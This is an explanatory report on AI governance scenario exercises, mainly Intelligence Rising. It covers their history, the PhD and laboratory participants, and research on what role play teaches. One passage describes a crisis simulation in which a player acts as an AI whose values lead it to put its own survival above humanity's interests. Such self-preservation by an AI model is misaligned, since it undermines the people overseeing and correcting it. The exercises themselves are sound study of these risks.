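# Scenario exercises on transformative AI for PhD students and frontier laboratory staff

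## What these exercises are and where they came from

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players run governments and technology companies as artificial intelligence (AI) grows more powerful. A typical session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of briefing slides for players, lists four teams: the United States, China, the Chinese company Tencent and Google's parent company Alphabet. One player may be a president and another the head of a company's AI laboratory. Each round represents two years. The teams bargain with one another, choose two actions each (such as passing a law or breaking into a rival's computers) and assign their researchers to AI projects.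 The facilitator then rolls dice to settle what succeeds and tells everyone how the world has changed. Play stops after ten to fourteen imagined years, and the group discusses what happened, including what some players did in secret.

### The terms

Researchers and trainers use several overlapping names for these sessions. The broadest is *scenario exercise*, which covers any session where people make decisions within an imagined but plausible course of events. A *tabletop exercise* is a scenario exercise lasting a few hours, in which players talk and state their actions and a facilitator decides the outcomes. Deciding the outcomes is called *adjudication*, whether by judgement, rules, dice or a mixture. In a *free-form role play*, no fixed rules limit what players may attempt, and the facilitator judges the results. The *debrief* is the discussion afterwards, where participants learn of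 hidden actions and argue about the lessons.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) classifies Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise, a format larger than a decision game and smaller than a full-scale war game. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually don't affect the story. A full-scale war game can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

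The players practise *AI governance*, meaning the laws, agreements, company policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI. They regulate, tax and sign agreements, or choose not to.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object to the usual labels, "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), because they draw attention to how closely a machine matches the human mind, and a system could change society enormously without matching it. They prefer "transformative AI", a term writers were already using in very different senses. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The political scientist Michael Horowitz used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which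 is a much lower threshold.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone look at earlier technologies and find that what their effects had in common was *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. Nuclear weapons permanently altered how great powers calculate about war, but their effects fell mainly on warfare and international relations. Electricity affects most of daily life, and removing it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. The agricultural and industrial revolutions went further still. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations, and the industrial revolution changed the long-run trends in output, health and energy use in a way that electricity alone does not seem to have done.

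These cases give three levels of change. At the lowest, AI might transform a single domain, as nuclear weapons did. *Transformative AI* changes society about as much as earlier general purpose technologies such as electricity. *Radically transformative AI* (RTAI) would change it about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. CSER formally defines RTAI as AI that could cause practically irreversible change. The change must be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. It must also be extreme enough either to radically alter the measures of human progress and well-being or to reverse social trends previously thought practically irreversible.

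RTAI is the end point of Intelligence Rising, and the early free-form sessions usually continued until it appeared. The definition doesn't specify how large a change in the measures counts as radical. This would be a bigger problem for forecasting than for the game, where the facilitator can announce that RTAI has arrived. The players' slides use "transformative" even more loosely, applying it to AGI, a term Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to move away from, and to CAIS (comprehensive AI services, a collection of narrower systems that together do the work of a general one).

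### War games and scenario planning

The oldest ancestor of these exercises is the war game. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces it to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, where it taught strategy without the losses of a real battle, and a century later the writer Spenser Wilkinson championed it in the British army. Those games were played with two armies on a board. By the 1960s analysts such as Norman Dalkey of RAND, an American defence think tank, were gaming nuclear catastrophe, where moving troops across territory mattered much less. Later designers took on diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations.

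Scenario planning also goes back to RAND, where Herman Kahn pioneered it in the 1960s. Planners write out several futures that are plausible, though not necessarily likely, and prepare for each. Its most famous success was at the oil company Shell, which, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. The story made scenario planning popular in business, though one firm's experience in one crisis is weak evidence that the method works. Participants in scenario planning usually explore the futures as a single team, whereas participants in a war game play against each other. Intelligence Rising combines the long-term outlook of scenario planning with the opposing players of a war game.

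### How Intelligence Rising developed

In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried out a role play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of CSER. CSER's account has three players and notes that the game "did not end well". Avin went on developing the idea in Cambridge with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and a seed grant from the Long Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, supported the work. (Accounts that date the game from 2018 seem to count from this later phase.)

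For two years the sessions were free-form. By the time of their 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues had tested the game, mostly in this form, at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. Players chose their own roles, including heads of government, generals, robotics firms, advocacy groups and the United Nations, and could try anything they could think of and had time for. Sometimes the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out the role. To keep the game realistic without making players too cautious, the designers suggested as a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

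The results could be strange. In one game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, but most people were content because they had a universal basic income and other social services. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that somebody had developed AGI, and the sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

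This freedom made every outcome depend on the facilitator's own view of how the world works. The designers tried to keep that view accurate by following AI research and inviting players to dispute the outcomes in the debrief. The freedom also made the scenarios vary so much that the designers could hardly find patterns across them.

In late summer 2019, a five-day design sprint with a wider group of collaborators at the Future of Humanity Institute produced the first complete structured game. Two teams played states and two played multinational companies, and all four committed to their moves before learning what the others had done. The game included a technology tree, a chart of AI advances in which players must reach earlier ones to unlock later ones, so the facilitator had to imagine less of the technical progress. CSER credits the codified rules with making sessions more consistent,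 letting a wider range of people participate fully, and reducing the expertise the facilitator needed.

The structure also narrowed the subject, because the designers built the game around questions they already found pressing: how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get built, when a laboratory decides to keep a project secret, and how far a state will pay for the damage its own corporate champions cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the conditions of play as resembling a race to advanced AI. Some of the players' racing therefore comes from the set-up, and readers should bear this in mind before treating what happens in the game as evidence about the world.

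A second sprint followed in Oxford in February 2020, the same month that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox presented their paper at a conference in New York. Early in the pandemic, the team turned to an online version, which it began testing in April. The team appealed for test players on an early website for Intelligence Rising. It said that some knowledge of AI, international relations or game design would help but enthusiasm was enough, and that the organisers would try to match people of similar knowledge. The team worked on the online game for about a year and a half, and in-person play resumed in 2022. Between September 2020 and July 2024, the facilitators ran the 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that Gruetzemacher and colleagues later analysed. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of that analysis, report another large rule change in 2023, when the team added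 a policy tree alongside the technology tree.

By then the project had become too large for a research group to run in its spare time. Its designers had made five versions for different audiences, including a board game and a free-form role play for large groups. In November 2022 a charity named Technology Strategy Roleplay was registered in England and Wales. Avin is one of its three trustees. The game's assets passed to the charity in 2024, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in the conflict-of-interest statement in the 2024 version of their paper. The disclosure is appropriate because Avin conceived the game, helps govern the charity that offers it to clients, and is an author of most of the published research on it.

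Open Charities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, an online copy of the charity's register entry, lists income of £231,685 in the accounts to 5 April 2024 and £306,497 in those to 5 April 2025, the latest in the entry. Spending rose from £192,548 to £220,105, so the charity took in more than it spent in both years. It is a small organisation, and its main activity is still running the game. The entry does not separate grants from workshop fees, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the growth in income came from fees.

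*Intelligence Rising* is now also the name of a documentary, which premiered in 2026 at the CPH:DOX festival in Copenhagen and follows prominent figures from politics, military strategy, philosophy and technology through a war game about AI. The British Council's *Intelligence Rising* entry credits that game to Marc Warner, whom it describes as a founder and leader in AI, and doesn't mention Avin or the charity. Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising* page is raising money to screen the film for decision-makers and run war games with them in the United States and elsewhere. Anyone who sees the name will now need to check which game is meant, because research on the Cambridge game isn't evidence of how well Warner's works.

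### Why role play, and why AI developers

Avin reached his view of role play by comparing it with other ways of picturing what AI will bring. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) finds a weakness in each. Novels and films can depict anything, but they must entertain, and they tend to show robots rather than disembodied algorithms. Books by experts in one discipline are carefully argued, but their predictions are poor. Surveys show what respondents believe but not why. Extrapolating from trends fails when progress is uneven or self-reinforcing. Panels drawn from several disciplines give a fuller picture but risk groupthink. Official reviews of the evidence tend to avoid the most uncertain areas, which may be the ones that most need attention.

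Video games come closer, because the player acts and sees consequences. Avin had helped make one, a modification of *Civilization V* in which a world leader can win by building a superintelligence and can also destroy humanity in the attempt. But a solitary player explores only what the programmers put in. In a role play, experts and others can work out a future together, and the scenario can include trend lines and expert arguments produced by the other methods. Avin acknowledged that gaps in the group's knowledge can slow a session down or derail it, and that a great deal depends on the facilitator. He still concluded that there was "an unmet need for realistic and engaging AI futures role-play game systems".

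According to a note at the head of the chapter, this finding led directly to Intelligence Rising. But the survey first appeared in 2019, two years after the Oxford session, so it cannot have prompted the first role play. It is probably better understood as an argument for turning an improvised evening into a system that other people could run.

Avin and colleagues gave two aims in the 2020 paper: to explore possible futures, and to train AI developers and AI policy professionals to reflect on and prepare for the social and ethical challenges ahead. They didn't argue at length for including developers, but their reasoning is fairly clear from the game's design. They held that AI's future depends on the interacting decisions of many parties. People inside companies make several of these decisions, including whether to pursue a risky breakthrough or a marketable product, and whether to publish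 a result or withhold it. Four of the eight roles in the structured game were therefore company roles, with a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory for each firm. The designers wanted players to make such choices from a position of power, and to get them wrong while mistakes were still harmless.

Early play gave another reason to invite laboratory staff. Most players had some idea of what an American president cares about or can do, but far fewer had a similar idea of a technology company's chief executive or the head of its laboratory. Someone who works in such a laboratory can therefore teach the other players as well as learn from them. According to the players' slides, participants are there for their background in developing or regulating AI.

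In the 2020 paper, the designers acknowledged two biases in the game. It is told from the perspective of the powerful and teaches little about how AI affects people at the margins. It also assumes fast technical progress, partly because a decade of upheaval makes for better drama than fifty years of slow change, and partly because decision-makers would most need the practice if the upheaval came soon. The designers said they stressed this second bias in every debrief.

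The stated aims have shifted since. CSER now lists making RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible" as the game's first function, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues write of raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks. A session can convince participants that a particular future deserves worry without doing much to prepare them for a range of futures. The audience has also widened to include government and corporate policy teams and students of AI and technology governance. It still includes researchers. One of the five versions is a free-form role play for training AI researchers and high-level decision-makers, and CSER lists successive cohorts of AI doctoral students and leading AI laboratories among the game's users.

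## Which PhD cohorts and laboratories have taken part

CSER doesn't name any of these cohorts or laboratories. Its claim appears in a passage that invites organisations to ask for a quote, so it is reasonable to read it partly as advertising. The best public check is an appendix to the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. For each of the 43 games, it lists the date, the facilitators, the type of client, the client's location and whether the client paid. It doesn't name the clients either, but it shows how often the game was run for companies and universities.

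### The 43 games

University courses were among the most frequent clients, with seven games. Think tanks and non-governmental organisations together had another seven, and AI companies had four, less than a tenth of all games.

| Client type | Games | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| University course | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Student group | 6 | 3 | 3 |
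| Conference | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI company | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Academic group | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 22 | 21 |

The main text of the study has a small error on payment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that 38 games took place outside conferences, 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39. They also describe all five conference games as unpaid, but the appendix lists one of them, held in the United States in March 2023, as paid. Counting that game with the conference games leaves 21 paid and 17 unpaid games outside conferences, which matches the total of 38.

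A bigger problem in testing CSER's claim is that the list is incomplete. It begins after the free-form years, for which Avin and colleagues identify no clients, and leaves out every game that used the policy tree introduced in 2023. It also covers only games run by the three senior facilitators (Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher), although the team began adding other facilitators in 2023. The yearly count falls from 15 games in 2022 to 11 in 2023 and four in the first seven months of 2024, but these exclusions could account for much of the fall.

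Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the 43 games on their list as sessions of the structured online version, which some groups played in the same room on laptops and phones. CSER's version for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers is a free-form role play, so the list probably also omits sessions of that version. It includes nothing after July 2024. The absence of a laboratory or doctoral programme from the list is therefore only weak evidence that it never played.

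Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) described the project for a general audience but took its findings from the same paper, so press coverage doesn't provide a second source on who took part.

### The AI company games

Avin and Gruetzemacher ran the first of the four company games in May 2021, a paid session for a company in the United States. It was presumably online, because in-person play resumed only in 2022. In September 2021 Avin ran an unpaid game for a company in the United Kingdom. Gruetzemacher ran a paid one remotely in April 2022, for a company whose country the appendix doesn't list. In May 2023 all three facilitators ran an unpaid game for a British company, the only one of the 43 sessions that involved all of them.

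This supports part of CSER's claim, since AI companies have used the game and paid for two of the four sessions. It is unclear whether they were "leading AI laboratories", because "AI company" could mean a frontier laboratory, which develops the most capable general models, or a start-up that sells software for reading medical scans. There may also have been fewer than four companies, since the two paid sessions could have been for the same company, as could the two unpaid British ones.

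The appendix doesn't list the players' jobs, which is a more serious gap than the missing company names. The designers wanted developers to play because of the decisions they make at work. A session for a company's policy team and one for its research leads would both count as games at an AI company, but the policy team's session would be much weaker evidence that the game reaches the people who make those decisions.

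The company games reached few people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that games outside conferences had between 4 and 20 participants, and usually 8 to 12. If the four company games were of the usual size, they reached 32 to 48 people in total, and they can't have reached more than 80. Three of the four took place before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the future they explored must have seemed more speculative to most of the participating staff than it would to later staff. The list has no company games from its last fourteen months.

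All seven university courses paid, while half of the AI company games were free. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that facilitators received a fixed rate for games with paying clients but often chose to run these games without taking the fee. They don't explain how the team decided whom to charge. The team may have waived the charge because it was keen to reach developers, or the companies may have agreed to help test the game. An unpaid session is weaker evidence of demand than a paid one, because the client gave up only a few hours of its staff's time.

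### University courses and doctoral students

All seven university course games were in the United Kingdom. Two took place in May 2021, one in January 2022, two in July 2022, one in January 2023 and one in January 2024. Fox facilitated all seven, the first five with Avin.

The three consecutive January games look like a regular slot in an annual course, which would produce the "successive cohorts" that CSER mentions. This is inference, and the course may not have been doctoral, because a master's programme or an undergraduate module would also be a "university course" and would appear the same way in the list. If it was doctoral, British centres for doctoral training would be natural clients, because they admit PhD students in yearly cohorts and teach them partly as a group. The connection may have come through a facilitator's university, since Fox took his doctorate in computer science at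 Oxford.

A page from a doctoral centre could show whether its PhD students took part in Intelligence Rising, but no centre appears to have published one that names the exercise. The closest examples describe something else.

The blog of the Interactive AI centre for doctoral training at the University of Bristol describes a team that imagined future worlds shaped by AGI. Two of its five members were PhD students at the centre. The others were a civil servant, a researcher in human-computer interaction and a researcher in creative informatics. The team came together through friendship and shared interests. They discussed how humanity might make progress on existing crises such as climate change, then wrote visions of areas of life that AGI could affect, including art and religion. This scenario work is broadly related to Intelligence Rising, but the members built a world together instead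 of playing rival governments and companies.

The second example is closer to cohort training but further from AI scenario exercises. STAI CDT (2025), the centre for doctoral training in safe and trusted AI, reports on a two-day retreat in July 2025 that brought together PhD students from all its cohorts. It opened with an interactive session called "Disagreeing Well", in which staff of the venue, Cumberland Lodge, taught students to handle disagreements constructively. The session wasn't an exercise in AI governance, though the skill would be useful in a simulated negotiation between superpowers. The retreat suggests that a doctoral centre could include such an exercise in a similar event, since the students were already in one place with time set aside for structured discussion.

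Other categories of games may also have included doctoral students. An "academic group" could be a research group made up largely of PhD students, and some student groups and non-academic training courses probably included them too. Together with the university courses, these categories account for 22 of the 43 games, so it is quite likely that a fair number of doctoral students have played Intelligence Rising. It is much less clear whether a doctoral programme made the game part of its teaching year after year. That would be more interesting, because it would mean that the people responsible for training AI researchers had tried the game and asked for it again.

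The team probably has some of the missing information. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recording who the participants were, among other things. They completed it for only 17 of the 43 games, although they also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of games. The designers could still do much to confirm CSER's claim, without naming any clients, by adding the level of study to each university entry and the participants' main occupation to each company entry.

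### How players come to the game

The team made an early appeal for test players, but most people have come to Intelligence Rising through a group they belonged to that arranged a session. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this was true of all 38 games outside conferences and that the groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Existing facilitators also recruited new ones through their professional networks. As a result, participants came largely from circles already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. They also tended to be younger, better educated and better off than the general population.

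The five conference games drew on an even more specific audience, since all of them took place at effective altruism conferences. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many people in it work on risks from AI. The players didn't know one another beforehand. These games had 20 to 60 participants each, which gives a total of about 100 to 300. The other 38 games, at the usual 8 to 12 players, would have involved roughly 300 to 460 people, so the conference games account for a larger share of the players than of the games.

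Participants generally knew something about AI, though their knowledge ranged from a layperson's to an expert's, sometimes within a single game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort the games by the players' occupations:

- In at least 10 games, more than half of the participants were working in AI development or AI governance.
- In another 15, more than half were training to enter those fields.
- In another 14, at least a couple of participants were doing one or the other.

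From this they conclude that at least 39 of the 43 games included some participants with expert knowledge. "Expert" is a generous term, because a game counts towards the 39 if as few as two people in it were still training for the field, and in some of the largest games two people would have been a small minority. The first figure, at least ten games with a majority of working professionals, is more informative. Since only four games were for AI companies, at least six of the ten must have been for other kinds of client. But the figure combines people who build AI with people who work on its governance, so it doesn't give the number of developers who took part.

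This experience makes the play more realistic, as the facilitators argue, but it also makes the participants a poor sample for almost any wider conclusion. People who organise a four-hour session on the dangers of advanced AI probably take those dangers seriously already, and a game that goes well with them might go quite differently with a product team that had been told to attend.

The games were also limited geographically. The clients were in the United Kingdom for 21 games, the United States for seven, Belgium for three, Sweden for two, and France and Singapore for one each. The other eight games were fully remote. None of the 35 games with a stated location had a client in China, even though Chinese roles are a standard part of the game. So the people guessing how Chinese leaders would behave have mostly been in Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise the general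 problem and would like other teams to run such games in other regions and with other audiences.

Booking the game as an existing group also conflicts somewhat with the designers' view of who should play together. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received the same information made different forecasts depending on the role they were told to play. They take this as a reason to prefer larger and more varied groups, in which players can counter each other's biases. An existing group is convenient to recruit and its members can keep talking afterwards, but they are likely to share many assumptions. The facilitators of the 43 games noticed that players with a technical background concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. A session made up only of a laboratory's researchers could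 therefore be weakest on governance, the subject the exercise is supposed to teach them. Inviting a few civil servants or lawyers would be an easy remedy where the company allows it.

### Laboratory staff in other exercises

Steven Adler, the best-documented player from a frontier laboratory, took part in a different exercise, and only after leaving OpenAI. Lawfare's *Steven Adler* page describes him as a researcher who previously led OpenAI's dangerous capabilities testing, which tries to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported in January 2025 that he had left and had called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble".

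Adler later joined a crisis simulation based on *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research until superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. His online post *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes about a dozen participants and a facilitator from the team that wrote the forecast. The organisers had chosen the participants to play influential characters and expected them to draw on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. The roles included the president of the United States and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety.

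Adler played the AI itself. At the start he rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers, like Adler, believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The resulting character wasn't evil, but it was to choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Adler had to pursue survival while the character grew more capable every round. He admits that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be.

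The role suited Adler's experience. He used to look for dangerous abilities in AI models, and in the exercise he had to think about how a dangerous model might use them. Former employees like him can bring laboratory experience to an exercise that no laboratory has commissioned. But Adler had publicly expressed worry about the race to AGI before he played, so his case doesn't show that a game can persuade a sceptical developer. Nor is one former employee's account evidence that OpenAI, or any other laboratory, uses such exercises to train its current staff.

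The wider record of the project doesn't fill this gap. According to *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises informed the forecast, along with feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Some of the people who gave feedback may never have attended an exercise, so the figure of 100 is not a count of participants.

Laboratories can also run incident drills, which rehearse the response to a particular emergency. If someone steals a model, for example, staff practise deciding whom to wake, which systems to shut down and when to tell the authorities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that war games suit this sort of planning, and businesses already use tabletop exercises for cybersecurity training. The same theft could happen in Intelligence Rising, where cybersecurity often comes up, but it would be one event in a contest lasting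 a decade or more. Players would consider whether to retaliate, whether an international agreement could survive, and whether the government should take over the company. The game's designers acknowledge that their strategic focus leaves no room to explore such an incident in detail.

A laboratory could be very good at emergency drills without ever having run an exercise on how governments and competitors might react to what it builds. A company's promise in its safety policy to rehearse emergencies is a reason to expect a faster and more orderly response when something goes wrong, but it isn't evidence that its researchers have practised thinking about those reactions.

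## Deciding what an exercise can teach that reading cannot

A laboratory or doctoral programme that wants its researchers to think about how governments and competitors will react can give them something to read instead of running a scenario exercise. They can read alone, at any time, without a facilitator. A four-hour session for ten people takes forty hours of their time, plus the facilitator's. It is worth running only if the players get something from it that they wouldn't get from the same hours of reading.

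### What reading provides

A reading list on AI governance can cover far more than a game can, and in more detail. It might include laws, company safety policies, surveys of experts, histories of earlier technologies and arguments about the worst risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the theft of AI models as one of the most common events in their games, and a player who has just lost a model to a rival is unlikely to forget that laboratories are targets. But the game reduces a country's or company's ability to steal and defend secrets to a score for "cyber power". To learn how thieves might get in and which defences would stop them, the player needs something like *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that the facilitators cite.

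Readers can also check what they read. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a study for their claim that regulators took about a hundred years to bring deaths from car accidents close to their lowest level. A sceptical reader can look up the study and ask whether cars are a good comparison for AI. Players of Intelligence Rising meet the same idea when companies outpace governments, as they do in most games. But the designers wrote rules that make companies race ahead unless governments regulate early or invest in anticipating what comes next. A reading list can be slanted too, but its compiler can correct this by adding an article from the other side, which is much easier than rewriting a game's rules.

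In his comparison of methods for exploring AI futures, Avin notes that specialists' books are hard to combine across disciplines, and that disagreement among experts can paralyse their audience. Someone who has read an economist on jobs, a lawyer on liability and an engineer on safety still has to work out how the three subjects affect one another. In an exercise, the group has to do this at least roughly before it can choose its next action.

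### Predicting what rivals will do

The best-tested argument for role play is that it shows how opponents will react to one another. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, explains that this is hard to work out by thinking because you have to predict one side's offer, the other side's response, the first side's response to that, and so on. The uncertainty accumulates with each step. People who act out the negotiation make the offers and responses themselves, so they don't have to imagine them.

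Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, tested this on real disputes. He and his assistants disguised the details so that participants wouldn't recognise the cases. In the role-play sessions, two people usually represented each side. They read and prepared for 20 minutes, then met their opponents and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Other participants read about the same dispute and predicted the outcome as outsiders. Both groups chose from a short list of possible decisions. Averaged across five situations, the role players' decisions matched what happened 56% of the time. The outsiders were right 16% of the time, which was worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

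In a further test, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of participants the role descriptions for two of the disputes, asked them to discuss the situation from the decision-makers' perspective, and then had them predict the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the role descriptions, so the role players' advantage in these disputes must have come from facing an opponent rather than from reading about the roles and discussing them.

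*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) added a stronger competitor, game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Across six conflicts, role players were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and people using their own judgement 28%. Commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better, so *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested three more conflicts, of types that game theorists had chosen to study, and combined them with five of the earlier ones.

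| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to win state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telecoms company tries to take over a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
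| Managers disagree about an investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role play was the most accurate method for all eight conflicts, although the players were students. The game theorists did no better on average than other students who simply gave their opinion, and game theorists who had more experience or spent more time on the problem were no more accurate. Yet when Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to estimate each method's accuracy, the median estimate was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role play (40%).

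In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested how accurately people could predict nine conflicts by putting themselves in the other side's position. The 27 naval postgraduate students they counted as experts were right 31% of the time, and the 103 organisational behaviour students they counted as novices were right 33% of the time. Guessing would have given 28%. Groups of novices who played out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. So a seminar leader who takes the easier option of following the readings by asking everyone to imagine being the Chinese government, instead of running an exercise, shouldn't expect much improvement in their predictions.

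These studies are less independent than their number suggests. Armstrong and Green collaborated and reused cases. Armstrong's chapter and Green's table report the same role-play results for the artists, the footballers and the appliance maker. Nearly all the disputes had ended before the tests, and Armstrong acknowledges that researchers may be drawn to cases with surprising outcomes, which experts predict badly. The football dispute is a useful exception, because a newspaper printed Armstrong's prediction of a strike well before it happened. Green looked for bias by comparing the conflicts that game theorists found easy with those they found hard, and role play reduced the error by nearly half in both groups.

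None of these experiments measured what the players learned, which is a bigger problem for training. The researchers only checked whether the players' decisions matched what really happened. The forecasts also came from repeated sessions, and Armstrong recommends about ten for a reliable prediction, while a doctoral cohort normally plays once. Even in these small disputes, with the possible decisions written out in advance, a single session was wrong about 40% of the time. A game with four teams, open-ended actions and a decade of imagined events has far more room for error. A student who sees the China team attack a data centre in one game learns that such a reaction is worth considering, but very little about how likely it is.

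So the percentages don't apply to AI, but part of the explanation for them probably does. If people who study a small dispute can't work out its moves and countermoves in their heads, AI researchers who have read about American and Chinese policy probably can't do so for a technological race either. Playing out the race should show them reactions they had overlooked.

Participants might still reject what they see in an exercise. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played their competitors in a series of trading simulations. The competitors' behaviour in the simulations differed so much from what the executives believed about the market that they ignored it. According to a manager at the company, the simulations turned out to be right, and the company suffered for ignoring them.

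### Seeing the constraints on other people

Players can also find out why someone in another job makes decisions that look foolish or wrong to outsiders. The fifth of Armstrong's situations shows how strong this effect can be. Participants played the board of Upjohn, an American pharmaceutical company, after the government's drug regulator had recommended taking one of the company's drugs, Panalba, off the market. An unbiased group of medical scientists had unanimously supported the recommendation. The board had 45 minutes to choose among five options, which ranged from destroying the stock immediately to continuing sales and fighting the regulator in court.

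Armstrong ran this session with 83 groups in 12 countries under conditions designed to match Upjohn's. None of the groups withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight, as Upjohn had. When he asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose that option. In a related experiment by other researchers, 44 people read the case and voted as board members who couldn't attend the meeting. Of these, 39% voted to withdraw the drug, but none of the boards that met in that experiment did.

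An AI safety researcher might read about a company that released a model despite warnings and conclude that its executives were careless. The Panalba results suggest that many readers who disapprove would have gone along with the decision if they had been involved. A researcher who has played the chief executive, and released the model, can better ask what would have to change for someone in that job to choose differently. This could matter a good deal to people who design safety procedures that executives will have to follow under pressure. The game theorist Martin Shubik, whom Green quotes, similarly thought that playing roles opposed to one's own interests could give "insights hard to obtain in any other manner".

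The insight a player gains from a role depends on how accurately they understand it. Players on the Panalba board needed only about a page of background, since most adults can imagine what directors worry about. Playing a national leader takes more knowledge. In Intelligence Rising, an American election can replace the president mid-game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had difficulty switching from a president of one party to one of the other. Someone who has never read about how the White House makes decisions might leave with a vivid but wrong idea of its constraints. A few pages on the real powers and obligations of each role would help, and would take little time compared with the session.

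### Deciding under pressure with partial information

A good policy paper sets out the considerations in order, and the reader can stop to think or reread. The people who make the decisions usually have less time and less information. Intelligence Rising recreates these conditions by limiting each team to two actions a turn and letting teams act in secret. A government team may therefore have to choose between negotiating a safety agreement and responding to a cyberattack, without knowing whether its negotiating partner was behind the attack.

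Players are under the most pressure at the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that last-minute negotiations between the superpowers usually fail to produce an arrangement that satisfies both. When the teams do draft a hurried agreement, one of them often breaks it, and the game ends in cyber or military conflict. Players with three minutes left and no verification system probably understand why trust-building has to start early better than readers who quickly agree that trust takes years to build.

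There is some evidence that people are bad at predicting behaviour under pressure unless they act it out. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, the experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% obeyed to the end. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the figure, and they said 1%. As Armstrong recounts, another researcher later had 30 people act out the role of participant, and 80% were fully obedient. The role players overestimated obedience, but they were much closer than the students. This suggests that acting out a stressful situation can correct a bad guess about it, but a result about obedience in a laboratory is little evidence about AI policy.

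Much of the pressure in a game is artificial, because a team in Intelligence Rising usually has two or three players, while real governments have departments that work on many problems at once. In early structured games, according to Avin and colleagues, players overwhelmed by the number of possible research projects sometimes chose at random or settled quickly for one that seemed good enough. The designers thought this was partly a product of the rules, though they suspected that real decision-makers could face a similar problem if AI progress sped up. Players learn from the game what it is like to decide with too little time, but not how well real institutions would cope.

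Players may also miss lessons that a reader would find easily. The order of events matters in AI governance because early choices about regulation, secrecy or military use limit what is possible later. The designers want players to think about this, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that most showed no awareness of it when setting policy, perhaps because they were too busy with the current turn. A text can make the point in one sentence with a historical example.

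### Making a distant future feel plausible

People can follow an argument that AI might transform society within a decade and still not take it seriously. Avin and colleagues cite the scenario researcher Harvey DeWeerd's observation that readers tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, although they would readily accept the same events if they had already happened. In a scenario exercise, the change comes in small steps, and the players remember the decisions that led to most of them, such as approving a product that went on to replace half of all office jobs.

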